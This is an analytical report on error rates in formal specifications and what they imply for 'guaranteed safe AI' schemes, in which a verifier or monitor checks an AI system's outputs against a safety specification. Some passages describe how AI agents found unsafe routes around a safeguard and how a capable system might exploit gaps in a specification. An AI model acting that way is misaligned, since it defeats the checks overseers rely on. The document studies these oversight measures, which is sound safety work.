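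A specification's error rate depends heavily on whether its authors have studied the logic properly. Before the test in the table, the 2023 class took one on ordinary temporal logic, which also asked them to read formulas and match them to traces, and got 8% of it wrong. The embedded-systems students took nearly the same test after one lecture and got 36% wrong.

### Reading a formula back

Because p excludes mistakes that authors correct themselves, it also depends on how well they notice a wrong clause. In their first study, Greenman and colleagues also asked people to explain formulas in English. Students got 23% or 24% of the explanations wrong, and researchers 15%. So reading formulas is easier than writing them, but still hard enough that authors will miss some mistakes.

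*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people can check a whole specification. The specifications were written in *signal temporal logic*, which adds numerical quantities and time limits to temporal logic. Each of the 62 participants saw 30 games of capture the flag, with a specification for one team's moves in every game. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

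Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They tended to approve whatever they saw. They did well on valid specifications, but when a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more than half the time. Writing the symbols out in English made no significant difference. The 13 participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

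The 55% of wrong answers is not an error rate for clauses, because nobody in the experiment wrote a clause and each answer depended on a whole specification and a game. It does suggest that authors will often fail to notice when a clause they wrote permits too much.

Participants' scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of only about nine points if all participants had been equally able. If people differ as much when they write clauses, one average error rate will describe few of them well.

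### Formulas that hold trivially

A clause such as G(alarm ⇒ F reply) holds trivially if no alarm ever goes off. Beer and colleagues, who gave the first formal treatment of such trivial passes, wrote that typically 20% of specifications hold trivially in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, this always pointed to a real problem.

The problem could be in the design, in the assumptions about its surroundings or in the formula itself, so 20% is not the share of wrong formulas. If a quarter of the problems were in the formula, 5% of formulas would be wrong and hold trivially. The 20% also leaves out wrong formulas that don't hold trivially. The figure summarizes experience, and no published counts support it.

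### Theorem statements that somebody rechecked

Lean statements of mathematical problems are a large body of logic that other people have checked again. A person or an AI system reads a problem in English and writes it in Lean, much as the author of a specification turns a requirement into a clause. Researchers have rechecked four well-known collections:

- miniF2F has 488 problems, many from school competitions. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* compared every Lean statement with the English.
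- ProofNet has 371 undergraduate exercises. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, corrected the version for the current Lean language.
- Formal Conjectures has thousands of statements, many of them open research problems. Its maintainers audited a fixed set of 100.
- AnnalsChallenge has the main theorems of 50 recent papers from a leading journal. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, wrote the statements by hand over ten months, reviewed each one in depth and then had AI systems look for mistakes.

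| Collection | Statements checked | What the checkers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 | Impossible to prove | 3% |
| miniF2F | 488 | Much easier than the English problem | 17% |
| miniF2F | 488 | Somewhat easier than the English problem | 18% |
| miniF2F | 488 | Any error or simplification | over 61% |
| ProofNet | 371 | Any mistake in the Lean statement | 32% |
| Formal Conjectures | 100 | Any unfaithful statement | at least 14% |
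| AnnalsChallenge | 50 | Mistakes left after expert review | 22% |

The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In the miniF2F rows, the same 488 statements have an error rate of 3% if only statements that are impossible to prove count, and over 61% if every departure from the English does. Some departures matter little in a specification. For example, one miniF2F statement assumes that three expressions are not zero. The English problem doesn't state this assumption, but anyone who solves the problem can prove it. A clause should count as correct if it permits and forbids what its author intended. This standard is stricter than counting only unprovable statements as errors, but looser than counting every departure from the English.

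The 14% error rate for Formal Conjectures probably understates the rate for research problems, because 43 of the 100 statements were simple tests or supporting facts, nearly all of which have proofs. Browning and colleagues report 511 fixes by October 2026 across the whole collection of 3,604 statements, which is also 14 per hundred. Some statements may have needed several fixes, however, and others may still be wrong.

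Most of these errors would remain even if the requirements were clear. *Formal Conjectures* sorted 291 fixes by cause, and at least 83% of them corrected a mistake in translating an English statement that was accurate and explicit.

But English requirements can be wrong too. In seven of the 50 journal papers, the AI audit found that the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption. Most of these slips were trivial. For instance, one theorem allowed a quantity to be zero, a case it was surely not meant to cover. A faithful translation of such a theorem would still be wrong, as would a faithful translation of a requirement that omits an obvious exception.

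### From a statement to a clause

These rates need two corrections, one upward and one downward. The upward correction accounts for review, because experts had already reviewed the statements in AnnalsChallenge, whereas p describes a clause that only its author has checked. If the reviewers caught 60% of the mistakes, as spreadsheet inspectors typically do, then the 22% of statements still wrong after review were 40% of those originally wrong, so 55% were wrong before review.

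The other correction is for length. A research theorem usually has several conditions and may come with its own definitions, so it is more like a group of clauses than a single one. Suppose that a statement has ten conditions, which go wrong independently and at the same rate. By the conversion formula from the section on elements, a 55% error rate per statement then means

1 - (1 - 0.55)^(1/10) = 7.7%

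per condition. With 20 conditions it would be 3.9%, and with five it would be 14.8%. Nobody has counted the conditions, so this gives only a rough range.

Lean also has traps that a clause about true-or-false signals doesn't. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks for such traps and other faults on 13 versions of five collections. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, more than half of them about division, subtraction or functions such as square roots used outside their normal range. A temporal-logic clause has traps too, such as the exact meaning of "until", but fewer.

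For 398 of the warnings, software could prove that a statement was unprovable, trivially true or reliant on an unproved assumption. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against treating their counts as error rates, because many of the 13 versions overlap. The counts do show that such checks find few of the faults. In ProofNet, the checks proved five faults, while the experts found 118 wrong statements.

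Expert verdicts are not final either. Poiroux and colleagues also published 3,752 pairs of Lean statements, each with a human verdict on whether the second statement matched the English. *SemantEq* (2026) reviewed the favourable verdicts among 1,303 of these pairs and reversed 102. The original reviewers had approved about 30% of all pairs, so the reversals were roughly a quarter of their approvals in this subset. Some reversals may reflect a different standard, because the new reviewers asked whether the two Lean statements were equivalent, not whether the second matched the English. But every reversal changed a verdict from "right" to "wrong", which suggests that people checking logic approve too readily, as they did in the capture-the-flag experiment.

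Error counts from the specifications of working systems would be better evidence than any of this, but they are hard to turn into rates. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite studies of industrial projects in which faulty specifications caused a substantial share of the problems during proof attempts, but calculating p requires the number of clauses and the number that were wrong. They also mention seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, whose developers revised its specification many times before it matched what they intended.

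### AI systems as authors

AI tools now help to write most new statements in Formal Conjectures, so the error rate of an AI author also matters. For *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Lean experts judged translations by three AI systems in 2025. The best, Kimina, translated 88% to 91% of the original English problems correctly when allowed up to 128 attempts to produce a statement that Lean accepted. On problems with their full competition wording, it translated 75% to 77% correctly. Another specialised system, Herald, was correct about 66% of the time, and the general-purpose model o4-mini about half the time.

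Published accuracy figures can be much too high if another AI system does the judging. An automated judge rated 97% of Herald's translations correct, but experts accepted only about two-thirds of them. The judge treated small differences in wording as unimportant even when they changed the meaning.

AI systems have improved greatly since then, so an error rate of 9% to 25% per problem is probably too high for a current model. Recent results on error checking also suggest this. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, many with known errors. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. In the AnnalsChallenge audit, the newer models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found mistakes in 11 statements that specialists had written and reviewed. A model that can find such mistakes in other people's work can probably avoid many of them in its own, though the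 audit didn't test this.

After the researchers fixed those mistakes, nobody reported another in the first weeks after release, even though AI systems proved 40 of the 50 theorems in that time. That is encouraging, but 50 statements are too few to establish a very low error rate. If 6% of such statements were wrong, a set of 50 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no errors.

### Three rates for calculation

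These figures all need adjusting before they can be used as p, and how to adjust them is a matter of judgement. The three rates below are for clauses that their author has finished but nobody else has reviewed.

**The low estimate is 1%.** It suits a trained author who has clear requirements, uses a few familiar patterns such as "always, if a then not b", and has tools that show what each clause permits. It is at the bottom of the range of error rates for spreadsheets and code. None of the groups who wrote temporal logic had a rate nearly this low, so the estimate depends on the clauses being much easier than the test questions.

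**The middle rate is 5%.** Most specifications probably mix simple clauses with a few hard ones. If one clause in six is as hard as the test questions and goes wrong 25% of the time, as in the 2024 class, and the others go wrong 1% of the time, the average is 5%. The rates per condition from AnnalsChallenge, between about 4% and 15%, are mostly higher, but they come from research mathematics. The middle rate is also reasonable for a current AI author until somebody measures an AI's error rate on comparable clauses.

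**The high estimate is 20%.** It suits a specification whose writers have only recently learned the logic and whose clauses are mostly as hard as the test questions, for example because they describe the order of several events. It is just below the error rates of 21% and 25% for students who had recently learned the logic. The researchers had higher rates, 28% and 34%, but they worked quickly and had little reason to check their answers. The rates above 60% came from near-beginners, who shouldn't be writing a safety specification.

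For the 300-clause specification, the three rates give an expected 3, 15 and 60 wrong clauses. The probability of at least one error is 95.1% at the low rate and practically 100% at the other two. At the high rate, even a four-clause specification is more likely than not to contain an error.

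## What does the model predict for a safety specification with hundreds of clauses?

With the corrections from the earlier sections combined, the probability that a 300-clause specification contains an error that matters is about 20% under favourable assumptions and about 95% under unfavourable ones. The error rate per clause explains more of this gap than any other input. Even 20% is high for a document meant to guarantee safety, which is a problem for plans to make AI systems safe by proving that they meet a specification.

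### Guaranteed safe AI

The main plan of this kind is *guaranteed safe AI*. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* as an alternative to relying on tests, which can miss dangerous behaviour. The AI system doesn't act on the world directly. Its outputs must first pass a check with three components:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs would affect its surroundings.
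- The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The proof is only as good as the world model.

For a self-driving car, they suggest a "rulebook" of driving rules, some written in temporal logic, and a smaller set of core rules for situations the designers did not model. They also rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything humans might want in any situation). Level 3 covers a few safety properties that are easy to express formally, and level 6 covers safety comprehensively but takes great effort to write. A handwritten specification with 300 clauses would probably fall between levels 3 and 6.

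The largest test of these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched the programme, which aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that AI was advancing faster than the programme's designers had expected, and that the programme would shift more of its effort to general tools for modelling and proof.

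Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, explained the new plan in a revised thesis in May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*. International agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It has moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to the tools, and its first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects. Specifications are still central to the programme, which ends in late 2027. Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully.

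### Combining the corrections

Each correction changes the expected number of errors or the way they are spread. Let u be the share of errors left after review and r the share of those that are consequential. The expected number of errors that matter is then

m = n × p × u × r

and the negative binomial formula gives

P = 1 - (1 + m/k)^(-k)

This assumes that reviewers find the same share of errors whoever the author is, so that review doesn't change k, the measure of clustering.

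In the favourable case, the error rate is 1% per clause, which gives 3 expected errors in 300 clauses. Two independent reviewers who each find 60% of errors miss 16% of them, leaving 0.48 expected errors. If 60% of those are consequential, as in the audit of 25 workbooks, 0.29 consequential errors are expected to remain. With the strong clustering found in the same audit (k = 0.4), the probability P that the specification contains at least one consequential error is 19.5%.

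The unfavourable case uses the middle error rate from the previous section, 5%, which gives 15 expected errors. It assumes that a fifth of them are invisible to reviewers and that there are enough reviewers to find all the rest, which leaves 3. If the AI system exploits every surviving error and errors don't cluster, P is 95.1%, the same value the running example started with, so unlimited review only makes up for the higher error rate. With just two reviewers, who each find 75% of the visible errors, P would be 97.7%.

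AI agents do find ways around partial checks, so assuming that a system exploits every error is less pessimistic than it may seem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that carried out transactions with software tools. Even when a safeguard blocked 94% of their unsafe actions, the agents found other unsafe routes. In most settings, they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely.

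The table adds a middle case that uses the 80% share of consequential errors from the illustration with strict and weak clauses and the k of 1.3 from the audit of 50 workbooks. The last two rows include q, the chance that a necessary clause is missing.

| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate per clause | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of errors left after review | 16% | 20% | 20% |
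| Share of those that matter | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Clustering | k = 0.4 | k = 1.3 | none |
| Expected errors that matter | 0.29 | 2.4 | 3 |
| **P** | **19.5%** | **74.3%** | **95.1%** |
| P if q is 10% | 27.6% | 76.9% | 95.6% |
| P if q is 34% | 46.9% | 83.1% | 96.8% |

The next table shows which input matters most. It starts from each extreme case and changes one input at a time to its value in the other case.

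| Input changed | Favourable case (19.5%) becomes | Unfavourable case (95.1%) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate per clause | 45.7% | 45.2% |
| Share left after review | 22.6% | 91.0% |
| Share that matter | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| Clustering | 25.0% | 57.5% |

The error rate has the largest effect in both columns. Clustering has the second-largest effect in the unfavourable case but little effect in the favourable one, where errors are rare. Review seems unimportant only because both cases already assume a lot of it. Without any review, P in the favourable case would be 49%.

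Missing clauses can matter as much as the error rate. In the favourable case, using the spreadsheet experiment's q of 34% raises P from 19.5% to 46.9%. Reviewers hardly ever notice omissions, so reviews that remove most of the wrong clauses would leave q almost unchanged.

There is little direct evidence to compare with these figures. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) reports that researchers used software to check specifications written in a notation called Z and found flaws in most of them. Some of the specifications came from industry, and nobody had checked them by machine before. This fits a high P before review, though Rushby gives no counts of clauses or errors. Rushby also reports that other people found flaws in several of Rushby's own specifications, but that none invalidated the theorems proved from them. The share of errors that matter may therefore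 be low when nobody is searching for a gap.

### What a 5% risk would require

A developer can also work backwards from an acceptable P to the error rate it requires, as Carhart did for missiles:

p = 1 - (1 - P)^(1/n)

For a 300-clause specification to have at most a 5% chance of containing an error, the error rate per clause after all reviews must be no more than about one in 5,850. People make errors much more often than this even at simple tasks, and Panko puts the rate for flipping switches at about one in 200. Even the rate for thoroughly tested program code, 0.1% to 0.3% of lines, is 6 to 18 times the target. If 5% of clauses are wrong at first, reaching the target would take seven independent reviews that each find 60% of the remaining errors. It would take five if 1% are wrong.

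Panko made a similar calculation for spreadsheets in 2000, writing that most large ones will contain errors unless the error rate is close to one in 10,000 cells. His goal is much easier than a 5% chance of error, but it requires a lower error rate than one in 5,850 because large spreadsheets have many more elements. The average spreadsheet in a survey Panko cites had 6,000 cells, which gives it a 45% chance of containing an error at a rate of one in 10,000. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a rate of one in 117,000. A 300-clause specification with one error in 10,000 clauses would have a P of only 3%.

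Showing that authors have reached the required accuracy is harder still. Suppose that an analyst checks N clauses and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 - p)^N. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 5,850, the analyst needs this chance to be at most 5% at that rate, so

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p) ≈ 3/p

which is about 17,500 clauses, or 58 specifications of 300 clauses each. If the analyst finds a single error, the number rises to about 27,700.

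These numbers assume that the analyst notices every error. If the analyst notices only 60% of them, the analyst needs about 29,200 clauses without a detected error. If the analyst cannot detect some errors at all, no number of clauses is enough.

Clustering also means the analyst needs more evidence. If only ten authors wrote the clauses, and authors in general differ as much as a k of 0.4 implies, the analyst needs about 26,000 clauses to draw a conclusion about the average author. If errors come in blocks of ten, 17,500 clauses contain only 1,750 independent chances of a mistake, so the analyst needs 175,000 clauses to establish the rate per clause.

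An analyst who cares only about P can avoid the problem of blocks by counting whole specifications. If 59 specifications by different authors are all free of errors, the analyst can be 95% confident that P is at most 5% for specifications of that kind, however errors are grouped within each one. But a developer who needs a safety specification for a new system is unlikely to have 59 comparable ones to examine.

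### The probability of perfection

Engineers who certify aircraft software have a similar problem. Their usual target for the probability of a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion per flight hour. Rushby cites a calculation that testing software to that standard could take 114,000 years. Certification rules therefore require evidence that the software is correct, but it is unclear how to convert that evidence into a failure rate.

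In the same paper, Rushby explains Bev Littlewood's suggestion for connecting the two. An assessor estimates the *probability of perfection*, the probability that the software will never fail however long people use it. Perfection is more than correctness, because software that meets a wrong requirement is correct but not perfect. One way to understand this probability is as the share of perfect programs among all those that similar teams might have written for the same task by the same methods. For a specification, the corresponding number is 1 - P, where P includes the chance that clauses are missing.

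Perfect software never fails, so the chance that a program fails on a given occasion is

P(fails) = P(imperfect) × P(fails, if imperfect)

The second factor is at most 1, so the chance of failure can't exceed the chance of imperfection. For a specification with a P of 20%, that is a weak guarantee for any one occasion, but it doesn't get weaker with use. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses will almost certainly fail within 10,000, while a specification with an 80% chance of being perfect still has that chance after 10,000 uses. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* gives this as one of two reasons for using the concept, since some systems must get through their whole lives without a failure.

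The other reason is that it helps with systems that have a backup. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analyse this case in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Aircraft often have a complex main system and a much simpler monitor that steps in when the main system fails. An assessor can't simply multiply their failure rates, because the inputs that defeat one may also defeat the other, as happened with the programs Knight and Leveson's students wrote. But whether the monitor is perfect doesn't depend on the input, so a main system failure on a difficult input doesn't make the monitor any more likely to be imperfect. The assessor can therefore multiply the main system's failure rate by the monitor's probability of imperfection. If both are one in 10,000, the combined system fails at most once in 100 million uses.

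The same calculation could make an imperfect safety specification useful. Suppose an AI system attempts something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, and a monitor blocks any action that violates the specification. If P is 20% and the monitor is otherwise perfect, a dangerous action gets through in at most one task in 5,000. If P is 95%, the limit is about one in 1,050, so the guarantee is hardly better than having no monitor.

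However, the multiplication is valid only if the AI system's failures don't depend on whether the specification is wrong. If developers train the system to satisfy the specification, training may reinforce dangerous behavior that a gap in the specification allows. The two kinds of failure are then correlated, and multiplying their probabilities underestimates the risk. Keeping the monitor's specification out of training would remove one source of this correlation, though a capable system might still find a gap once deployed.

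We also need a basis for the number. Rushby thinks an assessor could plausibly put the probability that the formal statements behind a proof are imperfect at about one in 10,000. To justify this, engineers would first have to challenge the statements in several ways, such as trying to prove things that ought to follow from them, looking for counterexamples to things that ought not to, and running the specification as a program. Rushby had small, simple monitors in mind and treated wrong requirements as a separate problem.

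For a specification with 300 clauses to have a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, no more than one clause in three million could be wrong. Even a monitor with ten clauses would need an error rate of one in 100,000 per clause. Reaching that rate from 1% would take eight independent reviews that each find 60% of errors. Rushby's challenges may work better than ordinary review, but the one in 10,000 figure is an expert's degree of belief, and no count of errors supports it.

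Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, update such an estimate as failure-free use accumulates. Suppose that a specification starts with a 20% chance of being imperfect, and that an imperfect one would lead to a visible failure once in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the chance that it is imperfect falls to about 1.2%. But if an imperfect one would fail only once in a million uses, the chance is still almost 20%. The result therefore depends heavily on what the assessor believes about failure rates beforehand, and much of the paper is about how to express such beliefs.

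### Can anyone write an adequate specification?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that people can write the specification and the world model at all. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) accepts that AI will probably help with proofs but argues that the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling and specification. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the verification covered only faults within the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

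Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A developer with a proof still has to convince people that the world model matches reality, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Both critics value formal verification for ordinary software and object mainly to guarantees about the physical world, such as a proof that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would mean simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

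Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* questions whether a correct specification is possible for most systems. Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, spent several years trying to specify the PDF format. PDF has an official standard, but many files break it, and each PDF reader repairs them in its own way. For most files in a large collection, nobody could say whether they were valid. The resulting specification described neither what PDF readers do nor what they should do. When Galois asks clients whether a system should allow some unusual behaviour, the clients have often never thought about it.

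The compounding formula applies only if every clause has a correct version that its author might fail to write. If nobody has decided what the system should do, a clause has no correct version and the error rate p has no meaning, which is a more basic problem than a high error rate. The formula therefore can't be used to determine whether an adequate specification is possible, only to estimate how likely people are to get one right if it is.

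*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the main reply from supporters, argues that a specification doesn't need to define harm in general. It can describe a set of states that a particular system must avoid, and it can be deliberately cautious. For DNA synthesis, the paper suggests checking whether any protein made by a virus could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect people. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating a body.

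This kind of caution replaces weak clauses with strict ones. If only 30% of the remaining errors let something dangerous through, P for dangerous errors falls from 19.5% to 11.6% in the favourable case. But the system also refuses more actions that would have been safe.

Shortening the specification helps much more. With 20 clauses, a P of 5% requires an error rate of only about one in 390 clauses. Starting from a rate of 1%, two independent reviews that each find 60% of errors would achieve that and reduce P to 3.2%. But authors may shorten a specification by making each clause broader. If each of the 20 clauses replaces 15 narrow ones and is wrong 14% of the time, P before review is 95%, the same as for 300 clauses at 1%. Shortening therefore helps only if each broad clause is less likely to be wrong than the group of narrow clauses it replaces is to contain an error.

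Proofs can also remove clauses from the count. Each layer of a computer system, such as the program, the programming language or the processor, needs a specification. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* explains that if a single proof covers all the layers, people need to trust only the top and bottom specifications, because a serious error in between would make the proof fail. Researchers have done this for all the digital parts of an internet-controlled lightbulb. If 240 of the 300 clauses describe middle layers, only 60 still count, and P at 1% per clause falls from 95% to 45% before any review.

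The formula supports this argument more strongly than any other in the supporters' case, because the proof reduces the number of clauses without making the remaining ones harder. But the critics' objections still apply. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds doubt both the top layer, which states what people want, and the world model, which is the bottom layer for an AI system that acts in the physical world.

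Supporters also point out that developers can reuse a specification for many AI systems. Reuse alone doesn't lower P. If 100 systems each have their own specification with a P of 20%, about 20 of them will have a faulty one. If all 100 share one specification, there is a 20% chance that they all have the same fault. Reuse helps when developers spend the saved effort on checking. Three more independent reviews that each find 60% of errors would lower P in the favourable case from 19.5% to 1.8%, although they wouldn't catch invisible errors.

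Developers can also improve a specification over time. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help by criticising drafts and finding cases where two versions disagree. Revision lowers P if the changes are mostly corrections, but new clauses bring new errors. If a revision adds 30 clauses with an error rate of 1%, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them is wrong before review. AI help with the writing isn't yet reliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Each translation may contain many statements, so these figures don't give an error rate per clause.

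### Errors in the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the compounding argument to the world model, but not to the clauses of the specification. In a footnote, they suppose that the model's probability of being wrong at each time step is at most ε. A system that provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model will then meet it in the real world with a probability of at least (1 - ε)^n. Panko applies the argument to spreadsheet cells. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds argue from the difficulty of modelling the world, not from the number of things that could be wrong.

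A guarantee needs both the specification and the world model to be right, so the two kinds of error compound. If ε is 0.1%, the world model has a 74% chance of being right for 300 steps. In the favourable case, the specification has an 80.5% chance of being free of errors that matter. If the two are independent, the chance that both are right is about 60%.

Supporters answer that a world model can be right without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature is 20 degrees or 45. Vaguer predictions lower ε, but they also make it harder to prove that a system is safe. In their reply to critics, supporters also suggest guaranteeing safety for a short period at a time. The world model has a 97% chance of being right for a whole period of 30 steps. Ten such periods in a row carry the original risk, unless a monitor detects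 when the world departs from the model and switches control to a simpler backup system in time. These measures don't reduce the number of clauses, so an error in the specification remains from one period to the next.

The two sides disagree less about which systems are suitable. The reply accepts that the approach won't work for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety, and recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. Dalrymple and colleagues also list simpler uses, such as a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. A specification for that might need only ten clauses. With a 1% error rate per clause and two independent reviews, P would be 1.6%.
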